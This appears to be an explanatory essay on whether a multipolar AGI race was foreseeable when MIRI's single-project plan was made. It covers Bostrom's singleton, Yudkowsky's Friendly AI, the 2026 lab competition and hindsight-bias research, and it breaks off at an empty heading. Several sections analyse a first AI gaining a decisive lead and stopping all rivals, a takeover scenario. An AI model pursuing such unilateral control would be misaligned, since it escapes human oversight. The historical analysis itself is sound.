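# Whether a multipolar AI race was foreseeable when single-project alignment strategies were formed

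## The plan for a single AGI project and the race that followed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can do. In the 2000s and early 2010s, some of the first people to worry about the dangers of such a system planned for one careful team to build it before anyone else did. The leading figure among them was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher. In 2000 he co-founded a small non-profit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. By the end of 2026 no single team was clearly ahead. Three American companies were alternating in the lead, a larger number of Chinese developers were some months behind them, and participants in the early debates were still arguing about whether the plan had been good.

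### One project, far ahead of the rest

The plan depended on a belief about how fast AI would improve. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a better machine still, which could design a better one, and so on. He called the result an intelligence explosion, and the term now covers any rapid growth in capability that comes from AI systems improving AI systems, whether in one project or several. If new methods leak out quickly, or if progress depends mostly on chips that anyone can buy, several developers may go through the explosion side by side. The explosion is local if the gains stay inside one project and come fast enough to put it far ahead of all the others.

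The speed of AI progress mattered so much to the planners because it determines how large an advantage a lead in time gives. Suppose one team is thirteen weeks ahead of the next and capability doubles at a steady rate. The leader's capability is then 2^(L/T) times the other team's, where L is the lead and T is the doubling time. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 19 per cent better. If it doubles every week, the leader is about 8,000 times better. This is only an illustration, since capability is not a single number and nobody knows how fast such a process would run. But it explains how someone could expect many competitors and still think that the first team to reach an intelligence explosion would determine the outcome.

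In the single-project strategy, one careful team would build the first AGI. Yudkowsky called the system it should build Friendly AI, meaning a very powerful AI whose goals are good for humanity. The team would first work out how to give an AI such goals and keep them stable while the AI improved itself. It would then build the AI, which would become strong enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one.

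In *What is a Singleton?*, which a philosophy journal published in 2006, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and control the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine, and people inside it might pursue many different aims. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form one. One route he described was a decisive lead in AI, which the leader could use to keep others from catching up. The *Singleton* entry on the wiki of LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, also describes an AGI that has undergone an intelligence explosion as something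 that could form one.

Bostrom argued for a singleton, a single power at the top of the world order, largely because it can avoid arms races, while a world with many independent powers at the top may be unable to. He also noted that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad, with no healthier neighbours to copy or flee to. He warned that trying to create one by force while opponents still have significant power could have its own downsides and risks.

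SIAI's plan changed somewhat over time. In its first years it wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, because it assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Around 2003 Yudkowsky gave up that assumption, and the institute turned to what people now call the alignment problem, which is how to give an AI the right goals. It still thought it would probably build the AI itself. But under its revised bylaws of 2013, the institute, by then renamed MIRI, would build such a system only if that proved necessary.

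From 2015 Yudkowsky also proposed a more modest machine called a Task AI, which would do limited jobs and not govern the long-term future. The first project would use it for one large intervention that kept others from building dangerous AI, and people could then take their time over everything else. A Task AI needs a much smaller share of human values than a machine that runs the world. But the project building it needs almost as large a lead, because it cannot stop rivals that are already its equals.

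People disagree about how much of this MIRI meant to do itself. Some who knew the institute from the mid-2010s on remember its work as theory for whoever got close to AGI first, while others remember a serious intention to build AGI. Both versions required some project to be careful and well ahead at the same time, so the question of foresight is much the same for either.

### A short chronology

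- 2000: Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founds SIAI.
- 2010: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London, with AGI as its stated aim.
- 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others start OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory.
- 2021: Former OpenAI staff, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, found Anthropic.
- 2023–24: MIRI puts policy and public communication ahead of research. Its strategy update of January 2024 calls for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

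MIRI had set out to build the first safe AGI. In 2020 its leaders judged that the line of research they had placed most hope in had largely failed, and the institute later asked governments to make sure that nobody built AGI soon.

### The competition at the end of 2026

In a multipolar race, several developers of similar strength compete to build AGI first, under pressure to hurry. This describes the leading developers in late 2026 well, but those behind them less well.

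The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the race, though Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, still has its headquarters in London. Meta and newer American firms such as Thinking Machines Lab are behind them. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts the three American leaders with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. Among the best known are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and Zhipu AI (which makes the GLM models). Europe has a smaller part in the race. Its most prominent independent developer is Mistral AI in Paris, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) includes no European company in its table of the month's releases.

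The dates in that table show how quickly the releases came. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and Google released Gemini 4 Carbon the next day. Alibaba followed with Qwen4-Max on the 16th, and OpenAI with GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a report in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, counts 14 models released by OpenAI, 12 by Anthropic, 11 by Google and 7 by Meta over the year to 18 November. Many of these are light, cheap models for everyday jobs, so the totals measure commercial rivalry better than they measure progress towards AGI.

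The most useful measure of model strength is the Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra led in mathematics, with a record score, and Fable led in software engineering. By 23 October Google had also caught up. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported Gemini 4 Argon level with Fable 5.1 at 166, just below GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which shared first place. Fable 5.1's score had moved by two points between the two reports, so a two-point gap means very little.

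The leading models changed in November, but the overall picture did not. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 overtook Gemini 4 Carbon with 65 points on a separate index from the firm Artificial Analysis. Fable got that score at its most expensive setting. One setting lower, the leading models all tie at 62, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

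None of this means that anyone has won the race. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's office, and none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

The gaps are wider below the leaders, and estimates of their size depend on what is measured. Most of these estimates concern open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run them. In May, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between a closed model reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it. On 3 December the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 for Amazon's Ergo.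 The gap is greater on tests of hacking and computer security. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared Zhipu's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models and found a lag of six to seven months.

Open-weight models are only a rough proxy for Chinese ones, since Ergo is American and Alibaba has not released the weights of Qwen4-Max. Still, the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index in late November was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 47 points to Fable 5.2's 65. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that a lag of three to six months could grow to nine, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese firms to rent advanced chips abroad and American developers have made distillation (training one model on another's outputs) harder. The nine-month figure is a guess about the effect of these measures, and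 nobody has measured an overall gap that large.

The money involved would have been hard to imagine at SIAI, which lived on donations. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, estimates that Anthropic's revenue is running at $81 billion a year and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. It values the companies at about $1.2 trillion and $1.25 trillion, and puts their commitments to buy computing power at $895 billion and $750 billion. These figures are one writer's compilation and deserve some caution, but their scale is consistent with capital spending by the largest cloud companies, which supply computing power. That spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026).

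Some leaders of the companies in the race have also asked for it to slow down. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some of the company's internal training curves and asked other developers to adopt a common statistical measure of progress that they could use to pace themselves before models reach critical capabilities. Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026), an article on a small Arabic news site, reports this along with a warning from Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, that decisions in 2027 will be crucial for keeping humans in control.

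Under Amodei's proposal, democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states, because otherwise, he wrote, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. He therefore wanted the lead to be as large as possible. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks that fear of China is no longer based on the evidence. Chinese models have stayed months behind on general tests, and a shortage of advanced chips holds them back despite any advantages China has in electricity or engineers. If Qian is right, part of the pressure to hurry comes from what developers and officials believe about their rivals, and it could persist even if those rivals fell further behind.

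### Two views of the early plan

Critics argue that the single-project strategy ignored an obvious race. Its premise was that AGI would give its owner enormous power. Anyone who accepted this would have a motive to build AGI, and governments and rich companies had far more to spend than a small non-profit. On this view, a critic in 2008 could have foreseen the race without knowing which companies would compete or which technique would work, simply by asking why an argument that had persuaded Yudkowsky's circle would persuade nobody else, or only careful people. Critics add that a plan that needs speed and secrecy leaves outsiders little chance to check the work, so even a team that came first might have made a fatal mistake without noticing.

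The other view is that the race looks obvious only now. In 2008 few organisations said they were trying to build AGI, and it was far from clear that money and chips would bring it closer. If AGI needed only a few more deep ideas, a small group of gifted people had a real chance of building it. Because of hindsight bias, people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, so a critic who has lived through 2026 is badly placed to judge how things looked in 2008.

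Defenders of the plan also argue, without relying on hindsight, that the planners made it because they expected other people to build AGI. If somebody was going to build it anyway, having a careful team get there first was a bad option, but perhaps better than the rest. On this account, foreseeing the race would have meant predicting that the rivals would be so many, so rich and so nearly equal, and that they would stay that way for years before any of them reached the intelligence explosion.

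## How to test whether something was foreseeable

Whether the race was foreseeable is several questions, which may have different answers. For example, someone in 2008 could have expected half a dozen AGI projects and still thought that all of them would be poor, or that governments would run them. A fair test takes each question separately, fixes a date, and uses only what people could read or observe by then. It also separates a prediction that one person once wrote down from one that any sensible planner should have acted on.

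### Six claims

The race of 2026 breaks down into six claims that a reader can check separately against old documents.

| Claim | What counts as predicting it |
|---|---|
| Several serious developers at once | At least three organisations try to build AGI in the same years, each with a real chance |
| Funding in the billions | At least one developer spends a billion dollars or more before AGI exists |
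| Companies rather than states in the lead | Private firms build the most capable systems |
| Rivals close in capability | The runner-up stays within about a year of the leader |
| Founders who accept the risk arguments | People who think AGI could be catastrophic start or run companies that try to build it |
| Haste at the cost of precautions | Developers cut or shorten safety work because a rival might get there first |

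The cut-offs of three organisations, a billion dollars and one year are somewhat arbitrary, but some cut-off is necessary because a vague prediction is almost impossible to get wrong. For example, nearly every technology that makes money attracts competitors, so a writer who said in 2008 that AGI would attract them deserves little credit.

Requiring someone to have foreseen all six claims would be too strict. If the claims were independent and each had a 60 per cent chance of coming true, the chance of all six coming true would be 0.6⁶, or less than 5 per cent. The real claims are connected, since money attracts rivals and close rivals rush, so the chance would be higher. Even so, a person could have got four claims right for good reasons and missed the other two.

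Closeness in capability matters most to the single-project strategy, which could survive any number of rivals as long as they were far behind.

Most of the six are easy enough to confirm for 2026. Haste is the exception, because nobody can observe the precautions a developer would have taken without rivals.

### Three dates

The evidence changed a good deal between 2008 and 2016, so foreseeability is better judged at three main stages than once for the whole period. At the end of 2008, neither DeepMind nor OpenAI existed. At the end of 2013, only DeepMind did. By the end of 2016, both were at work and Google owned DeepMind. Someone who still missed a claim at the end of 2016 therefore made a worse mistake than someone who missed it in 2008.

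Only material from before a given date counts as evidence of what was foreseeable then. This includes essays, blog posts, papers, surveys, mailing lists, company announcements and budgets. It also includes knowledge from outside AI that people could have looked up at the time, such as the history of the atomic bomb. Later interviews and memoirs can help locate these documents but are a weak substitute for them.

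People misremember their own predictions. *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper by Baruch Fischhoff, describes a study he ran with Ruth Beyth. Just before Richard Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their answers. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not. This is a reason for caution about MIRI in particular, since people who knew the institute now remember its intentions differently.

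### What knowing the outcome does to judgment

Fischhoff's main experiments used four events that the participants were unlikely to know about. These were the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two psychotherapy cases. Students at two Israeli universities read a description of about 150 words of an event and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One of five groups read only the description. The other four also read a sentence that presented one of the outcomes as fact. Each of these four groups was given a different outcome, so three of them read something false.

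The results for the Gurkha campaign, with 20 students in each group, were as follows.

| Outcome | Average probability from students who knew no outcome | Average probability from students who read that this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

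Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with 547 questionnaires, which gave him 24 comparisons like the four in the table. People rated the reported outcome as more likely in every comparison, whether it was true or false. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points and the largest was 23.4. Learning of an outcome roughly doubled its odds. If a fair-minded reader in 2008 would have given one of the six claims a 30 per cent chance, a shift of that size would raise that to about 46 per cent today.

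Knowing the outcome also changed which facts looked important. One fact was that British officers had learned caution from early defeats. Students who believed that the British had won rated its relevance 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for students who knew no outcome and 4.1 for those who believed that the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, a reader in 2026 may mistake a passing remark about competitors in an old essay on AI for its main point, although hardly anyone would have thought the remark important in 2008.

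Asking people to set aside their knowledge of the outcome hardly helped. Fischhoff told 80 other students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, and the average gain was still 9.2 points. He then asked 94 students to guess the answers of people who had not learned the outcome, and they overestimated by 8.7 points. A critic in 2026 who judges what SIAI should have known in 2008 is in much the same position as these students.

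Later research suggests that hindsight bias is common but modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). If answers are normally distributed, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 per cent of people who do not know it. An earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), found a correlation of 0.17, which corresponds to an effect of nearly the same size. The 2004 analysis also found smaller effects for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions.

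Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, closely repeated his experiment on ignoring the outcome with 890 people and found the bias again. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a replication database entry, gives the size as 0.60 standard deviations, well above the average in the 2004 review. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew an outcome and those who did not. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was only 0.12. FORRT lists another failure from 2024, but its description is so similar to that of Seda's study that both may refer to the same research.

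It seems fair to assume that hindsight raises people's estimates of how likely the race was by about ten percentage points on average. That is enough to matter in a close case, but too little to explain a disagreement between someone who thinks the race was nearly certain and someone who thinks nobody could have imagined it.

### Three grades of foresight

A claim was *stated* if someone wrote it down before the date and made it specific enough to be wrong. This standard is easy to meet, because a single obscure blog comment is enough.

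A claim was *expected* if informed people thought it more likely than not. The evidence for this has to come from surveys, or from several writers who reached the same view independently. One author's view is not enough, however confident the author was.

A claim was *actionable* if it was likely enough that a prudent planner should have prepared for it. The probability required depends on what is at stake. American negligence law often uses a formula that the judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. If B is the burden of a precaution, L the size of the harm and P the probability of the harm without the precaution, a reasonable person takes the precaution when B is less than P × L, or equivalently when P is greater than B/L.

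Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, based an experiment on this formula. Seventy-six Stanford students heard a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. An operator who watched the river through the winter would cost the city $100,000 a year, and a flood would cost $1 million. The operator was therefore worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent.

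Twenty-five of the students heard a recording of a planning hearing set before the bridge's first winter. Six of them, or 24 per cent, chose to hire the operator. The other 51 heard almost the same testimony in a trial, where the city had hired nobody, a barge had lodged under the bridge, and the resulting flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to consider only what the city had known when it made its decision. Even so, 29 of them, or 57 per cent, found that the city should have hired the operator.

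The students at the hearing may have underestimated the danger. Kamin and Rachlinski raise the possibility of a "foresight bias", in which people underrate events that have not happened yet. But the testimony gave the students a decent reason to save the money. The river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the past 60 years, and it had never risen as high as the new bridge. A trial may also encourage people to look for someone to blame more than a planning meeting does, which could explain part of the gap.

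The flood example shows that a claim can be actionable without being expected. A 15 per cent chance of a flood in a given year would justify the operator in acting, even though the city should expect no flood that year. The same could be true of a race. By the planners' own account, the loss from a badly built AGI would be close to total, while a small institute could have worked out a plan for a world of equal rivals in perhaps a few months. On those estimates, even a chance of a race well below half would have justified the work.

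But with a loss that large, almost any possibility passes Hand's test. A planner with few staff also has to consider which other dangers the same months of work could have reduced, so a remote chance of a race would not automatically have deserved attention. Even if the race was actionable, whether the plan was wrong depends on what else SIAI could have done.

### Remedies that work and remedies that do not

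*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's review of the field, concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has "no discernible effect", but that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might do some good. According to Kamin and Rachlinski, earlier researchers had also tried urging people to make more effort and rewarding them for unbiased answers, and neither worked.

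Kamin and Rachlinski tested a remedy for hindsight bias. The judge reminded 25 of the 51 students who heard the trial that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events might have turned out differently. The instruction made practically no difference: 14 of the 25 held the city liable, compared with 15 of the 26 who had not received it.

Considering other outcomes seems to reduce hindsight bias more when people have to state them. Kamin and Rachlinski note that the successful studies made participants give reasons why something else might have happened, or list facts supporting different outcomes. They include *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (Arkes, Guilmette and colleagues, 1988), which gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Kamin and Rachlinski describe the gains from such methods as limited and know of none that removes the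 bias completely.

Trying to list too many alternatives can make hindsight bias worse. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, asked people to list either two or ten ways an event might have turned out otherwise. Those who listed two showed no significant bias, while those who listed ten showed more than usual. Thinking of ten is hard, and people presumably took the difficulty as a sign that the event could hardly have gone any other way.

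Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce hindsight bias did not, on average, report smaller effects. Committing to predictions in advance may not help much either. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* describes a 2026 study in which Hartmut Blank and colleagues asked 351 people presenting posters at conferences how expected their results now seemed. Their answers were unrelated to whether they had registered their predictions beforehand. Blank's team had assumed that registration would matter, and concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general hindsight bias is.

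The remaining method is quick and has some evidence behind it. Before grading a claim, a reader can write down two specific ways it might have turned out false. For the claim that rivals would be close in capability, one group might have found a key idea and kept it secret, or a government might have taken over the leading project and closed the others. If either looks plausible on the evidence available in 2008, the claim was not certain then.

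### Counting the misses

In *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to his papers on the subject, Fischhoff credits Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor with much of his interest in hindsight. She showed how people came to blame the American naval commander, Husband Kimmel, for missing signs of the attack that were buried among many irrelevant ones. After the attack, anyone could pick out the signs that mattered.

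Old predictions about AI invite the same mistake, because so many people made so many different ones. Suppose that 200 people wrote about the future of AI before the end of 2016, and each answered yes or no to all six claims by tossing a coin. Each writer has a 1 in 64 chance of getting all six right, so about three of the 200 will do so, and about 19 more will get five right. A historian looking in 2026 for people who foresaw the race could write a convincing book about these 22, who described it almost perfectly by luck, but only by leaving out the other 178.

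To find out whether anyone had real foresight, the historian would have to count everyone who made predictions. Guessing alone would produce about three perfect scores out of 200, so 30 would be remarkable. The historian could also check how the 22 did on other questions. If they had only been guessing, they would get about half right, like everyone else.

Predictions are harder to score than coin tosses. Writers copy one another, so forty posts that repeat one essay's argument count as little more than one prediction. An author who lists a race among ten possible scenarios has not forecast a race. But someone who gave a reason for expecting rivals deserves more credit than a coin-tosser with the same score, if the rivals appeared for roughly that reason.

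The best protection against selective quotation is to search for everything people wrote on a question, such as who would build AGI, rather than for one answer to it. A search for early uses of the phrase "AI arms race" will turn up mostly correct predictions. The broader search will also turn up predictions of lone inventors and secret government programmes, and confident claims that nobody would build AGI for centuries. Surveys are better still, because the organisers record the wrong answers along with the right ones. Defenders of the early plan need to search the same way, since they could just as easily quote only the people who saw no race coming.

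### When hindsight is a poor excuse

It is also a mistake to dismiss every criticism of a failed forecast as hindsight bias, because some forecasts are careless. Even the largest shift Fischhoff measured, 23 percentage points, would not turn a remote possibility into a near certainty. If material from the time gives a critic good reason to think a claim was 80 per cent likely in 2008, a generous allowance for hindsight still leaves it more likely than not. However, Fischhoff's participants had known the outcome for only a few minutes, and the effect may be different for people who have lived with the race for years.

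Sometimes an outcome is evidence of how likely it was. Fischhoff gives the example of a judge who has seen four campaigns exactly like the one in Nepal, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the Gurkhas then win a fifth campaign, the judge can properly raise the estimate above 50 per cent, and simple counting would put it at 60 per cent (three wins in five). *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that courts have never systematically considered what an outcome reveals about earlier probabilities or the quality of a decision.

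The race is evidence of this kind. It supports the general views of technology and business that made a race seem likely, but only to a limited extent, because it is a single case. Nobody in 2008 had this evidence, so it can help show that the planners were wrong about the world, but not that they were careless with what they knew.

Criticism from the time is less affected by hindsight. If somebody objected in 2008 that a small team could not stay ahead of richer rivals, what we know in 2026 cannot have influenced the objection. It may still have been a lucky guess, which we can check by looking at the critic's reasons and other predictions.

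## What the single-project plans said about rivals

The people who planned for a single AGI project expected rivals. In most of their writing, the rival is someone careless who builds a dangerous AI without understanding it, and the careful team has to finish first. They wrote much less about rivals who understood the danger, had far more money than SIAI, and stayed only a few months behind the leader.

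### Careless rivals, 2001 to 2004

The earliest of the plans, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), warned that AIs might soon far surpass human intelligence, because an AI could rewrite itself, its owners could add hardware, and transistors are much faster than neurons. Yudkowsky therefore wanted designs that would stay safe even if the AI became extremely intelligent and nobody could restrain it by force.

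He wrote partly for other developers. The document was the background to a set of SIAI guidelines recommending design features that AI projects might soon need. In his policy chapter, he marked regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) with a minus sign and selective support (backing some projects over others) with a plus. So he already expected other people to work on AI, and he did not want governments to stop them.

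SIAI also had its own design and a timetable. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes an early statement in which the institute guessed that its AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, most likely in 2008 or 2010, depending heavily on funding. A team that expects to finish within ten years has little reason to think about what the industry might look like twenty-five years later.

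*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes the goal Yudkowsky would give a Friendly AI, which was roughly to do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. It opens with the competition his team faced. They would have to find money and people, solve the technical problems, teach the AI and set it running before anyone else "throws something together" that could only improve itself.

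He listed four ways in which a rival could wipe out humanity by mistake. It could find parts that worked by trial and error and combine them without knowing why they worked. It could let a system evolve with no fixed goal. It could have a sound theory of self-improvement but choose the wrong goal. Or it could replace understanding with raw computing power, which was getting cheaper. He thought more computing power would be no help to a team building a Friendly AI.

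On this account, the careful team has a harder job than its rivals. It also has a deadline, because each new generation of chips lowers the skill a rival needs. The careful team can win only if it is much better at the science or starts much earlier.

### Who would have to cooperate

Yudkowsky (2008) set out the plan most fully in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* that he had in draft by August 2006. He sorted strategies for reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate for each to work.

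A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or small group defects, and he considered such strategies unworkable. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large group to act, such as most voters in a country or most countries in the United Nations. That sometimes works, but it takes decades and some luck. A local strategy needs only one group with enough will, talent and money for the task. He thought local strategies were usually the most plausible. A hundred million dollars is hard to raise, he wrote, but far easier to get than a change in world politics.

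The figure gives some idea of the scale he had in mind, though he was not estimating the cost of AGI. By Parekh's estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic have each committed more than 7,000 times as much to computing power alone.

Yudkowsky argued that the right strategy for AI depended on what a single AI could do. If the first AI could not cause a catastrophe by itself, and a Friendly majority could protect people from the rest, it might be enough for researchers to copy one another's successes and for governments to penalise dangerous work. If one hostile AI could destroy humanity despite all the Friendly ones, and nobody could stop people from building more AIs, humanity was doomed. He compared this to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs eventually turns up.

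He thought it more likely that the first AI to pass some threshold of intelligence would determine the outcome. A hostile one could wipe people out, and a Friendly one could keep any hostile AI from doing so. He called this a first-mover effect and compared it to humans and chimpanzees, which are very close evolutionary relatives, though humans ended up with all the technology because they got there slightly earlier.

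The example of humans and chimpanzees shows how a slight lead can be decisive when those behind cannot copy the leader. A rival company, however, can read the leader's research papers and hire its engineers.

The chapter also contains a fallback in case intelligence did not jump sharply. Yudkowsky thought such a jump likely but said he could not calculate the odds. Without one, he wrote, it should be possible to switch to making a majority of AIs Friendly, and the work done for the harder case would still be useful. But he argued that a plan that assumed slow growth would fail catastrophically if a first mover appeared.

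This argument is reasonable as engineering, since a design that stays safe through a sudden explosion should also stay safe through a slow one. It is weaker as politics because, by his own account, a majoritarian strategy takes decades, so a group that waited to see whether a sharp jump was coming might start far too late.

The rivals in the chapter are again people who do not understand what they are building. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) feared that researchers would build AI by piling up working algorithms without deeply understanding the whole, and would wrongly believe the result was friendly. He also described a nightmare scenario in which powerful, publicly available techniques could be combined into an unfriendly AI but were useless for building a Friendly one. He said neural networks were too opaque for his purposes.

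Much of this came true. The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks that their makers only partly understand, and the basic methods are public. But several of the people who built these systems had accepted the argument that AGI could be catastrophic and went ahead anyway. Yudkowsky had worried mainly about researchers who had never considered the danger, a fair description of the field in 2006.

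### From new ideas to a single winner

Put together, these texts contain an argument with five steps, and each of them assumes something different about the competition.

| Step | What it assumes about rivals |
|---|---|
| AGI depends on new ideas more than on money or chips | They may be rich, but they cannot buy their way past a lack of ideas |
| A careful team has the ideas first | They are few, or much less able |
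| Its AI then improves too quickly for anyone to catch up | They are behind by more time than the explosion takes |
| Its AI stops others from building dangerous ones | They are still far weaker when it acts |
| So it matters who is first, and hardly matters how many compete | All of the above |

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a paper introducing SIAI to outsiders, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) gave the clearest statement about the role of ideas. They suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight, and that faster hardware would not solve it. They added that most people in the field also thought software was the bottleneck.

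Yudkowsky had gone further in the 2008 chapter, arguing that a lot of money could do harm. If the Gates Foundation offered a hundred million dollars for research on Friendly AI, he wrote, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to look relevant, and the likely result would be a mess of false solutions. He preferred multi-year grants for brilliant young people who had become interested on their own.

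That may well have been right about Friendly AI, which had no established methods and almost no researchers. But money might still help a developer who was not trying to make a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky himself thought that such developers could use hardware in place of insight. In the same chapter he joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. If that continued, the richest careless developer would eventually be able to beat the cleverest careful one. The plan assumed that the careful team would finish before then.

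The 2010 paper also explains why the intelligence explosion might be too fast for anyone to catch up. If the software was the last part to be developed, there would already be plenty of cheap hardware to run many copies of the AI at high speed. The easiest improvements would come first and later ones would be harder, which would slow growth. Yudkowsky and colleagues did not claim to know how strong this effect would be, but they still expected growth to be fast.

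This part of the argument depends on whether there are idle chips when the first AGI is built. If developers need every chip they can buy to build it, there won't be any. The AI can still run on the machines that trained it, which may be a great many, but it can't grow much further unless its owner buys more chips, and everyone else can buy them too. Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate was mainly about how fast the intelligence explosion would be and whether it would stay inside one project.

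In *Book review* (September 2008), the blogger Bayesian Investor thought some of the chapter's claims about how fast an AI could take over the world were implausible. But he thought the argument required only an important first-mover advantage, and that this advantage depended only weakly on speed.

A company that is first in a market can stay on top for years without growing explosively. But the first AI in this plan has to stop every other project in the world, including those of governments, so it must be far stronger than all of them. If it has to be a thousand times as capable as the next best system, its capability must double about ten times, so the doubling time can be at most about a tenth of the lead. A project two years ahead would have to double its capability about every ten weeks, and one three months ahead would have to do so every nine days. The figure of a thousand is arbitrary,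 but for any large figure, a shorter lead requires a faster explosion.

### How many rivals, and how far behind

The number of rivals matters little once the first AGI exists, but until then each additional project raises the chance that a careless one builds it first.

A simple model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose one project is careful and the rest are careless, and each has the same constant chance of success every year. Any of them working alone would take 20 years on average.

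| Careless rivals | Chance that the careful project is first | Average time between the first success and the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 20 years |
| 5 | 1 in 6 | 4 years |
| 20 | 1 in 21 | 1 year |

More rivals therefore make the careful project less likely to win, and shorten its lead if it does. The model leaves out copying, which would shorten the lead further.

A defender of the plan could answer that the projects would not be equally capable. If AGI depends on a few deep ideas, one excellent project may have a better chance than twenty mediocre ones combined. This is a good answer if AGI does depend on such ideas, but it means the plan could succeed against many rivals only if the careful team was exceptional. SIAI had little evidence that it was, beyond its members' opinion of their own understanding.

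If progress depends mainly on computing power, several steps of the argument fail. Rich developers can buy what they need, so a small team is not especially likely to be first. Rivals can see roughly what the leader spent and spend the same. The intelligence explosion itself may be slower, because the AI has to wait for chips and power stations, as human researchers did. A careful project also needs as much hardware as its rivals but uses part of it for safety. If growth is slow, a project a few months ahead has only slightly better AI than the runner-up and cannot stop anyone else.

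The close competition in 2026 has so far undermined only the expectation that a small group with better ideas would lead. It does not prove that the final steps were wrong, because three companies can stay within weeks of one another for years and one of them may still start an intelligence explosion that takes days.

### Arms races, a new mission and a conversation, 2010 to 2013

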